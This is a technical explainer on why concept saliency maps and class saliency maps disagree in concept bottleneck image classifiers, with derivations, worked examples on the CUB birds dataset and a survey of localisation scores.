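# Why concept saliency maps and input saliency maps disagree, and how to align them

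## What are concept explanations and saliency maps, and in what ways can they disagree?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a class, such as a species of bird. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and people can't read the reason for a decision from the millions of learned numbers inside them. Researchers have therefore developed several kinds of explanation. A concept explanation lists named attributes, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and gives each one a concept score, a number for how strongly the network rates that attribute as present. A saliency map marks the parts of the picture that most influenced an output of the network.

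A saliency map can be computed for a concept score, just as for any other output. Suppose a network receives a photograph of a red-winged blackbird and correctly outputs a high score for "red wing", then the right species. But the saliency map for "red wing" is bright over the bird's head and dark over the wing. The photograph and the map are not enough to tell whether the network computed "red wing" from the head, or used the wing and the saliency method produced an inaccurate map.

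### Models that predict through concepts

Researchers became interested in concept explanations partly because they were dissatisfied with saliency maps, which leave more room for conflicting interpretations than named attributes do. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw the same pixel-based explanations confidently drew opposite conclusions.

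The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. It chains two functions. A concept predictor $g$ turns the image $x$ into $k$ concept scores, and a label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a class:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

The class depends on the image only through the $k$ scores, hence the name "bottleneck". In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, $g$ was a deep convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) and $f$ was a single linear layer. Each class score is therefore a weighted sum of concept scores, and anyone can inspect the weights. A user can also intervene by overwriting a concept score, then see whether the predicted species changes.

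The two functions can learn separately or together. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels, and in sequential training it learns from the scores of an already trained $g$. Joint training minimises the class error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error, so the class error also affects the concept scores. On birds, the joint model got 19.9% of species wrong, compared with about 24% for the other two and 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. All three bottleneck models got about 3% of the concept labels wrong. This concept error rate measures whether the scores are correct, but doesn't show which pixels they came from.

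A concept embedding model (CEM) widens the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixed them according to the predicted probability $\hat{p}_i$ of the concept:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}.$$

The user sees $\hat{p}_i$, but the label predictor receives the vectors, which can hold much more information than one probability. Some of that information may bypass the displayed concept scores and still reach the class prediction.

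Other methods start from a network trained without concepts. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random images, and recorded the activity that both sets produce in one layer of the network. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by this activity. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV). The slope of the class score along this direction measures how sensitive the class is to the concept. This slope is one number for the whole image, so it doesn't show where in the image the concept matters. Even a random set of images yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeated the fit, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose results were consistent.

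The post-hoc CBM turns such directions into a bottleneck. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, took the internal features $h(x)$ of a finished network and projected them onto the vector $c_i$ of each concept,

$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{\langle h(x),\, c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2},$$

then trained a sparse linear layer to predict the class from these projections. Where the concepts fall short, a hybrid version adds a second predictor that runs straight from the features to the class. That is a bypass by design, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) names reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck as its price. Good accuracy is weak evidence that the directions mean anything: *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues from theory that even random directions can preserve enough information for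 the class prediction to do well.

A label-free CBM is trained without anyone labelling images for concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 to list the features that identify each class. They then used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to rate how well every training image fits each listed phrase. The concept layer learns to reproduce CLIP's ratings, and a sparse final layer, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, predicts the class. On birds this gave 74.3% accuracy with 211 concepts, close to the ordinary network's 76.7%. Any errors in CLIP's ratings become errors in the concept layer's training targets.

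### Four ways to draw the map

Every saliency method explains some output $S(x)$. Applied to the same photograph, the same method gives an input saliency map if $S$ is the score of the final class and a concept saliency map if $S$ is a concept score. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made concept saliency maps by tracing concept scores back to pixels. They also traced class scores back to concepts, which gives a list of important concepts rather than a map. An input saliency map traces the class score all the way back to the pixels.

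The plain gradient is the oldest and simplest of the four methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how fast the score changes when each pixel changes a little, and kept the largest absolute value over the colour channels $c$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij,c}}\right|.$$

Taking the gradient amounts to approximating the network near the image with a linear function and reading off its weights. This can miss important features where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is not 0. In the same way, a red wing could disappear from a gradient map if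 making it redder would not change the score.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The values over all pixels sum to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. The map depends on the choice of baseline $x'$. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a completely black wing gets no credit for "black wing", however much the network relied on it. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their wing maps.

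Integrated gradients also depends on the choice of a straight-line path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a rival method that averages over several paths splits it equally, and they concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Several sets of axioms single out the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance. Two reasonable saliency maps of the same network can therefore differ without either containing an error.

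Gradient maps at the level of pixels also tend to be noisy, and a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), presents Grad-CAM as the coarser alternative. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), who introduced it in *Grad-CAM*, worked on the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, small grids that each record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient over each grid (of $Z$ cells) to get a weight, sums the weighted grids, and discards negative values:

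$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The score can be any differentiable output, including a concept score. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, and a small bird's beak may fill less than one of them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) also note in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each cell in the usual deep networks can draw on most or all of the image, so a bright cell over the head doesn't prove that the evidence lay in the head's pixels.

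Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, according to how much each contributed, until the shares reach the pixels. The division rule can vary by layer. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), which applies LRP to bird CBMs, uses one rule for the first seven convolutional layers, another for the next six and a third for the linear layers on top. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, because it depends on how a network is wired as well as on what it computes.

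### The birds dataset

Most measurements of the mismatch use the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, CUB-200-2011 (CUB). It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. For each photograph, a single annotator marked 312 visual attributes as present or absent, with a certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). The dataset also gives keypoints for 15 body parts and records whether each part is visible. A keypoint marks a single position, not an outline, so anyone who uses it to define the concept region, the area in which a person would look for the concept, has to decide how far around the point the region extends.

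CBM research rarely uses the attributes in their original form. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wing", for example, every crow gets that label. They then dropped the rare concepts, which left 112. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that these were the concepts present in fewer than ten species. The voted labels are called class-level labels because they are identical for all images of a species, while the original instance-level labels each describe one photograph. A crow whose wings are out of view is still labelled black-winged at class level. Saralajew and colleagues find that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Instance-level labels also contain errors, since a single annotator sometimes marks a part that the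 photograph does not show.

Labels affect what a network can learn to use, because training on class-level labels rewards it for recognising the species as much as for detecting the attribute. Some concept datasets have instance-level labels instead, such as the radiologists' labels for the knee X-rays on which Koh and colleagues also tested their models.

### Three comparisons

When researchers write that explanations "disagree", they may have any of three comparisons in mind, and each needs different data.

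One way to look for disagreement is to compare the concept saliency map with the concept region, for example by checking whether the map for "red wing" is brightest on the wing. This requires someone to have marked the wing with a mask, a box or a keypoint. Margeloiu and colleagues made this comparison by eye and reported that maps for wing pattern spread over the entire bird. The comparison concerns locality, meaning that a concept score depends only on the concept region. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines the region more formally, as a smallest set of input features that suffices to predict the concept. It excludes concepts whose region is the whole image, since no pixels remain outside the region for the network to use wrongly.

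Another comparison is between the concept saliency map and the input saliency map. It needs no annotation because both maps come from the network, but it is the hardest of the three to interpret. A species score may depend on dozens of concepts, some of which lower it and some of which barely affect it, so the map for "red wing" need not look like the map for "red-winged blackbird". Agreement doesn't prove much either, because the class map and all 112 concept maps would match closely if they all covered the whole bird, even though no concept had been singled out.

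The remaining comparison sets a map, of either kind, against what the network does when pixels change. Cover the bright area and run the network again: if the map is right, the score should move, and covering a dark area should leave it roughly where it was. Raman and colleagues run a related test that dispenses with the map. They replace the region of concept $j$ with a constant value, an operation they write as $M(x, j)$, and record the change in the concept's score,

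$$\big|\,g(M(x,j))_j - g(x)_j\,\big|,$$

then repeat this with the region of an unrelated concept covered instead. The standard objection is that a bird with a grey rectangle on it resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may move for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues take the objection seriously enough to give up on such tests. None that they could think of, they write, separated the side effects of altering an image from a fault in the network or a fault in the attribution method. Their answer was to argue from axioms, but axioms cannot reveal whether a particular network used the wing. Altering the image at least bears on that question, and a control such as covering an unrelated region of similar size removes part of the doubt.

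A saliency map can correctly show which pixels a network uses for a concept and still miss the concept region. For their audit, Saralajew and colleagues built a bird model in which every concept score comes from a single small patch of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. The patch behind a score can be traced exactly, without gradients, so a map that marks it is correct by construction. With class-level labels, however, the scores for wing, tail and body concepts relied on the head instead. A map that marks the head for a wing concept is therefore accurate about the network but misses the wing completely.

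An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, whether or not people find it sensible. A concept score is grounded if it is driven by evidence a person would accept for that concept. The patch maps are faithful, but the wing scores they explain are not grounded.

A map can also highlight the wing when the score hardly depends on it, which is more deceptive because the map looks right. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that networks with randomised weights can produce saliency maps similar to those of trained networks. A method with that weakness may trace the outline of the bird, including the wing, whatever the network has learned. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so it is unclear how much of the spread in their wing maps came from the network rather than from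 the saliency method.

A score can also be local without being grounded. This would be true of a "red wing" score that responded only to wing pixels, but to the shape of the feathers rather than their colour. Papers also define locality differently. Saralajew and colleagues call a score local if it depends on one small patch, wherever the patch lies, whereas Raman and colleagues consider it a failure of locality if a wing score depends on the head.

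## How should the concept maps add up to the input saliency map?

When a CBM computes each class score as a weighted sum of concept scores, the gradient map of the class is the same weighted sum of the concepts' gradient maps. This holds for every image, whatever the network has learned. But a single concept map need not resemble the class map, because concepts that rely on the same pixels can cancel each other at those pixels, and a concept predicted with high confidence can almost vanish from the class map.

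### The chain rule

Write the score of one class as

$$y(x) = b + \sum_j w_j\,\hat{c}_j(x),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of concept $j$ and $b$ is a constant. The chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the class score at pixel $i$:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{\partial \hat{c}_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The equation is exact, and its right-hand side contains only the weights and the signed gradient maps of the concepts. The label predictor in the bird model of Koh and colleagues has this linear form. Saralajew and colleagues also used it in their audit. They fitted a linear layer without the constant $b$ to frozen concept scores, so the image could affect the class only through those scores.

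The sum also holds for other saliency methods if the map of a weighted sum of outputs equals the weighted sum of their maps. Integrated gradients meets this condition when all the maps use the same baseline $x'$. Concept $j$'s contribution to the class map then sums to $w_j\big(\hat{c}_j(x) - \hat{c}_j(x')\big)$ over the pixels. Grad-CAM meets the condition until its last step, which sets negative values to zero.

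The same split works at any hidden layer of a network without a concept layer. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied it to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. For a channel (one of the feature maps in a layer), they multiplied the slope of the output with respect to the channel by the slope of the channel with respect to each pixel, then summed over positions. This gave a separate input map for each channel, or for any group of channels.

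In a bird CBM the sum has many terms. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* used LRP to divide the class score for a photograph of a Baltimore oriole among the concepts, and 38 of the 112 contributed. The largest shares went to white upperparts (6.04%), yellow as the primary colour (5.83%) and a multi-coloured tail (5.39%). As a rough guide, if a class map were the sum of 38 unrelated concept maps of equal strength, each would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{38}$, or about 0.16, with the total. Real concept maps are related because most cover the same bird, so the true figure could be higher or lower depending on the signs of the weights.

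### Two concepts that cancel

In an example with invented figures, a photograph has three regions (head, wing and background), and a class depends on two concepts, A with a weight of +2 and B with a weight of −2.

| | Head | Wing | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of concept A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Map of concept B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A times +2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B times −2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
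| Class map | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

In the class map, the background value is negative and has the largest magnitude, even though the concept maps show that both concepts depend mainly on the head. At the head, A raises the class score by 1.6 and B lowers it by 1.2, which leaves 0.4. In the background, nothing offsets B's negative contribution.

The class map still correctly gives the effect of a change to the head that moves both concepts together. But it can't show that a change to the head that affected only A would move the class score four times as far.

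How a map is displayed can also change which regions look important. Clipping negative values to zero turns the class map into (0.4, 0.2, 0), where the head has the largest value. Taking absolute values gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.6), where the background has the largest value. Rescaling each concept map to a maximum of 1 before the weighting gives (0, 0.17, −1), where the head's value is zero.

Concepts cancel in this way only if they share pixels and have weights of opposite sign. Bird models can easily meet both conditions. Saralajew and colleagues traced wing, tail and body scores to the head, so these concepts share pixels. The scores would partly cancel in any class that weights some of them positively and others negatively.

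Indirect evidence suggests that opposing effects are common inside ordinary classifiers. Melander and colleagues found that, in the early layers of ResNet-50, channels with large positive contributions to the output also tended to have large negative ones. This link weakened in later layers, where concept layers usually are. But they compared positive and negative positions within one channel, so their result doesn't measure how often two concepts cancel at the same position.

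### Confident concepts fade

Many CBMs pass the raw output for each concept, its logit $z_j$, through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1. The chain rule then has another factor:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_j\,\sigma'(z_j)\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

At a logit of 0, the slope $\sigma'$ is 0.25. At a logit of 6, the concept score is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025, a hundred times smaller. Two of the models in *Towards a Deeper Understanding* gave scores about this high for a photograph of a Bewick's wren: 0.9973 for a brown crown and 0.9980 for pointed wings, where the slopes are about 0.0027 and 0.0020.

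Suppose that "red wing" has a logit of 6, "curved beak" has a logit of 0, and both have a weight of 2. "Red wing" adds almost 2 points to the class score and "curved beak" adds 1. Yet if both logits are equally sensitive to their pixels, the wing is about a hundred times fainter than the beak in the class gradient. Painting the wing black so that its logit falls to −6 lowers the class score by 1.99 points. If the class was leading a rival by 1.5 points, and the rival gives "red wing" no weight, this changes the prediction, even though the wing barely appeared in the class map.

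The concept saliency map for "red wing" doesn't fade in the same way. If it explains the logit, the factor of 0.0025 doesn't apply. If it explains the score, the whole map shrinks by that factor, but the usual rescaling for display restores its brightness. A user therefore sees a bright wing in the concept map and a dark wing in the class map. Integrated gradients can avoid this if its path from the baseline crosses the steep part of the sigmoid. With a baseline whose logit is −6, the wing receives its full 1.99 points in the class map. With a baseline that itself scores high on "red wing", the wing would lose those points again.

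### Where the sum stops holding

The chain rule still applies when the label predictor is nonlinear, but local slopes $\partial f/\partial \hat{c}_j$ replace the fixed weights, and these slopes differ from image to image. For example, if a class score were the product of the scores for "red wing" and "black body", the slope for "red wing" would equal the "black body" score. On a pale bird that score would be near zero, so the wing would drop out of the class map. With integrated gradients, the slopes also change along the path from the baseline, so there may be no single set of weights that combines the concept maps into the class map.

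Explaining the class probability instead of the class score has a similar effect, even with a linear label predictor. The softmax function turns the scores of all classes into probabilities $p_m$. For class $k$, the weight on concept $j$ then becomes

$$p_k\Big(w_{kj} - \sum_m p_m w_{mj}\Big).$$

A concept that supports every plausible class equally gets a weight near zero. As $p_k$ approaches 1, the entire map fades, as the map for a confident concept does.

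A bypass adds a term that no concept map contains. In the hybrid post-hoc CBM, the second predictor $r$ adds $\partial r/\partial x_i$ to the class gradient. In a CEM the extra term is harder to see. If the label predictor is linear and gives concept $j$'s vector the weights $v_j$, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j v_j^{\top}(\hat{c}_j^{+}-\hat{c}_j^{-})\,\frac{\partial \hat{p}_j}{\partial x_i} \;+\; \sum_j v_j^{\top}\Big(\hat{p}_j\frac{\partial \hat{c}_j^{+}}{\partial x_i} + (1-\hat{p}_j)\frac{\partial \hat{c}_j^{-}}{\partial x_i}\Big).$$

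The first sum covers effects that pass through the probabilities the user sees. The second covers pixels that change the vectors without changing the probabilities, and its size in a trained CEM has to be measured. Some designs make such a term visible. For example, the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits the score of every output token exactly into a part from known concepts, a part from unknown concepts and a residual, so a user can see how much of an output the named concepts don't explain.

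Clipping negative values can break the sum even when the network satisfies it. *CE-FAM* (2025) makes concept maps with the Grad-CAM recipe, using the gradients of concept scores instead of class scores. If the label predictor is linear, these maps, weighted by $w_j$, add up to the class map before clipping, but may not afterwards. Suppose the background lowers concept B by 0.3, and B has a weight of −2. The background then raises the class score by 0.6. It is bright in the clipped class map but dark in the clipped map of B, because clipping replaced the −0.3 with zero.

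Some methods build the class map from concept maps. *SL-CBM* (2026) defines it as a weighted sum of them. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), which is for networks that are already trained, uses more steps. It first maps where each concept appears, clips the map at zero, divides it by a reference value and caps it at 1. It then multiplies this map by the LRP relevance of the class. Finally, it weights each concept's map by how far the class probability drops when the concept's area is blanked out, and adds up the weighted maps. The concept maps add up to the final map by construction, but that map is neither the gradient map nor the LRP map of the class. Their agreement is therefore no evidence about the network, and Elisha and colleagues rely on separate tests, including ones that perturb the image.

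The concept maps also won't add up to the class map if the two come from different saliency methods. For example, LRP passes relevance through a sigmoid unchanged, so a concept with a logit of 6 keeps its full strength in an LRP map. Comparing LRP concept maps with a gradient class map would then show a mismatch that would not appear if either method were used for both.

### Splitting one class map by concept

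Concept relevance propagation (CRP) works in the opposite direction: it starts from the class map and takes it apart. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on LRP. In the basic LRP rule, neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and receives the input $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ from neuron $i$, where $a_i$ is the activity of $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. With $z_j$ as the sum of these inputs, neuron $i$ gets back

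$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

Each neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. At a chosen layer, CRP applies a mask that sets $R_j$ to zero for every neuron outside the chosen concept, and then propagates the remaining relevance down to the pixels. The resulting concept-conditional map shows the part of the class relevance that passed through that concept. Because the rule divides relevance proportionally, the conditional maps for all the channels of one layer add up to the ordinary class map, so Achtibat and colleagues describe the ordinary map as a superposition of concept maps.

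Their example is an image classifier's prediction of "dog", with channels for "fur", "eye" and "snout". "Fur" has more total relevance than "eye", but the dog's eye stands out in the ordinary class map because the relevance of "fur" is spread over the whole coat, while that of "eye" falls on a few pixels. Some of the relevance of "snout" also falls on the eye. To use invented numbers, if "fur" has 60 units spread over 6,000 pixels and "eye" has 20 units on 100 pixels, "fur" gets 0.01 per pixel and "eye" gets 0.2, which makes "eye" twenty times brighter.

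The same thing happens with birds. For a northern flicker, the ordinary class map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. CRP found separate channels for red spots and black eyes on the head, dots on the torso, and elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature. Achtibat and colleagues also note that class maps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. If a wing is dark in a class map, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

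The concept maps add up whether or not the concepts are named correctly. Achtibat and colleagues chose names such as "red spot" by looking at example images, which they call a subjective reading. A channel may also respond to several things. In a CBM, the names are given in advance, and the mask can be applied to the concept layer itself. With a linear label predictor and the basic LRP rule, concept $j$ receives the relevance $w_j\hat{c}_j$, and its conditional map is its own LRP map multiplied by $w_j$, as in the chain rule.

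In *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, two of the four bird models gave positive relevance only to concepts they predicted as present. The other two often did the reverse, giving positive relevance to absent concepts and negative relevance to present ones. One of these had no sigmoid between its two parts, so an absent concept can have a negative score, and the product of weight and score is then positive if the weight is also negative. That would explain the reversed signs in this model, though the paper leaves the cause open.

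CRP requires a rule for passing relevance through every layer. If a network's last layer is linear, the class score can be split exactly among concepts without such a rule, though at the coarser resolution of the last feature grid. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) groups a trained network's feature vectors into concepts, each spanning its own set of directions. It then divides the feature vector at every position into one part per concept and a remainder that no concept covers. Multiplying each part by the class weights gives one heatmap per concept, and these heatmaps and the remainder's add up exactly to the class score, apart from the constant term. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a related method, interpretable basis decomposition, which writes the class weights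 as a combination of concept vectors plus a residue.

For a photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues found concepts that looked like livery, windows, blue lights, a building and tyres. Only the remainder, mostly background, counted against the class. They also mapped where each concept was present and where it counted in favour of the class. Over ten ImageNet classes, the average correlation between these two maps was 0.45, so a map of a concept's presence is only a moderate guide to its influence on the class, even when the maps add up exactly.

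### Concept maps outside the sum

A concept map need not explain any quantity that the network uses. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, make concept maps for networks trained without concepts. Each CAV depends on a flat boundary, which is a weakness because a network can tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart without placing the striped animals together on one side. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore let a concept occupy several clusters in the network's internal features, and call the combined area a concept activation region.

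They collect 200 images with the concept and 200 without it, and record the internal features of each. A kernel $\kappa$ measures how close two sets of features are. For a new image with features $h$, the concept density is its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h, h_n^{-}).$$

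A classifier trained on the same examples sets the border of the region, but its yes-or-no output has no usable gradient, so the saliency map comes from applying integrated gradients to the density instead. The regions seem to capture the concepts. On CUB, the share of a class's images that fall inside a region correlated at 0.86 with the share that truly have the concept, compared with 0.52 for the corresponding CAV scores.

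Crabbé and van der Schaar then compared these concept maps with ordinary integrated gradients for the true class, on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and CUB. The correlation was below 0.25 in absolute value on all three. They count this as a success, since a concept map that matched the class map would add nothing. Most concept maps were also at best weakly correlated with each other, except for pairs that depend on similar features, such as "loop" and "curvature" in digits, at 0.71. For striped and solid backs in birds, they report a negative correlation, but the printed figure is a positive 0.86.

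The low correlations don't show that anything is misaligned. The density is measured from outside the network and has no weight in the class score, and the network may not use the concept. The ordinary maps also explained the class probability, which causes fading. For birds, we would expect low correlations anyway, just from adding up dozens of concepts. A higher correlation wouldn't show that a concept supports the class either. In the example with A and B, the map of B has a correlation of +0.30 with the class map, although B counts against the class.

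### Which disagreements point to a fault

A class map can differ from the map of one of its concepts even when the network works as designed. Cancellation, a saturated sigmoid or a concept spread thinly over many pixels can each cause the difference. It is therefore fairer to train the weighted sum of the concept maps to match the class map, because a loss that pulled every concept map towards the class map would penalise the network for these normal effects.

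The sum also provides a check that needs no annotation. Take signed gradient maps of the class score and of every concept score, and subtract the weighted concept maps from the class map. In a linear CBM without a bypass, the difference should be zero apart from rounding. Anything larger means that information reaches the class by another route, or that the code contains an error. With absolute values a weaker check remains, because

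$$\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right| \le \sum_j |w_j|\left|\frac{\partial \hat{c}_j}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A pixel that is bright in the class map can't be dark in every concept map unless there is a bypass, though a pixel that is dark in the class map can still be bright in some concept maps. The first claim may not hold if the concept maps have been clipped or separately rescaled for display.

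Margeloiu and colleagues found that concept maps for leg colour missed the leg with more than one saliency method. Cancellation between concepts can't make a concept map miss its region, because a concept map contains no sum over concepts. That leaves the network or the saliency methods as the cause. The check on the sum can't show which, because it would give zero even if the network computed its "leg colour" score entirely from the head.

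## How is the mismatch scored on the maps, and what have such studies found?

To check whether a map for "leg colour" lies on the leg, researchers need an annotated concept region and a rule for scoring how well the map matches it. Several such rules exist, and the same map can score well on some and badly on others. On bird images, most published scores for standard CBMs are low, and a few are barely higher than the score of a randomly placed region.

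### Turning a map into a score

A saliency map gives every pixel a value, whereas a mask or box only separates inside from outside. Most scores therefore start with a threshold: pixels above it form the highlighted area $B$, and the rest drop out. Counting pixels in $B$ and in the concept region $M$ then gives four common scores:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap M|}{|B\cup M|}, \qquad \mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2|B\cap M|}{|B|+|M|}, \qquad \text{compact IoU} = \frac{|B\cap M|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|B\cap M|}{|M|}.$$

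Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area shared by the map and the region by the total area they cover. Dice equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so it gives the same information on a different scale. *SL-CBM* added compact IoU because large highlighted areas can inflate the usual scores. It also weights its overlap scores by classification accuracy, so they can't be compared with unweighted scores from other papers. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports coverage as REP. In machine learning, compact IoU and coverage are usually called precision and recall.

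In an example image of 16 cells, the region for "red wing" covers 4. One map highlights 6 cells, 3 of them in the region. A second highlights the whole image, and a third highlights one cell of the wing.

| | 6 cells, 3 in the region | All 16 cells | 1 cell, in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dice | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Compact IoU | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

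IoU and Dice don't distinguish the second map from the third, although one is useless and the other correctly locates the wing. Coverage alone would rank the useless one higher. A paper that reports only one of the four scores therefore omits the size of the highlighted area.

Other scores need no threshold. The pointing game checks only whether the brightest pixel lies in the region, and counts a hit if it does. The energy-based version, which *CE-FAM* uses, is the share of all saliency that falls inside the region. Suppose that in the first map one of the three wing cells has a value of 5 and the other five highlighted cells have 1 each. The wing then has 7 of the total 10, a share of 0.70. The brightest cell is on the wing, so the pointing game also counts a hit.

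CUB has keypoints instead of part outlines, so it needs other variants of the score. Jeon and colleagues annotated their own points and boxes. Their inclusion score is the fraction of concepts whose highlighted area contains the point for the right body part. The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), which comes from body pose estimation, counts a hit if the brightest pixel lies within a set distance of the keypoint, usually a fraction of the object's size. With a tolerance of 0.15 and a bird 200 pixels long, the brightest pixel can be up to 30 pixels from the keypoint.

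Keypoints also have problems. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) uses pointing accuracy as one of its two main measures, but it averages the left and right keypoints for eyes, legs and wings. If a bird spreads both wings towards the camera, the average of the two wing points lies on its body.

Correlation compares two maps pixel by pixel, so it also works without a region, for instance between a concept map and a class map. It ignores overall brightness and contrast. It is 0.45 between the 6-cell map and the wing region, and undefined for the map of all 16 cells because that map doesn't vary. Background can greatly inflate it. For example, a bird might fill 20 of 100 cells, half of them head and half body. One map is 2 on the head and 1 on the body, the other is 1 on the head and 2 on the body, and both are zero elsewhere. The two maps correlate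 at 0.76 over the whole image but at −1 within the bird.

### What a random map would score

These numbers mean little without a baseline. In the 16-cell image, six cells picked at random have an average IoU of 0.19 with the wing, and about one in eight such picks scores at least 0.43, the first map's IoU. *CE-FAM* plots IoU against the percentage of pixels kept for the map, an ideal map and a random map, and finds that the random curve rises with the share of the image that the mask fills. The baseline is therefore higher for a large concept such as "white belly" than for a small one such as "black eye".

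The size of the highlighted area can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Jeon and colleagues compared a label-free CBM with their own model, which they train with an extra loss meant to localise concepts. They made Grad-CAM maps only for concepts that the language model GPT-4o judged to be present in the image. On birds, inclusion rose from 65.3% to 72.4% and coverage from 37.6% to 51.2%, but mean IoU only went from 28.3% to 29.7%. The highlighted area, as a multiple of the region, follows from the other two scores:

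$$\frac{|B|}{|M|} = \frac{\text{coverage}}{\mathrm{IoU}} + \text{coverage} - 1.$$

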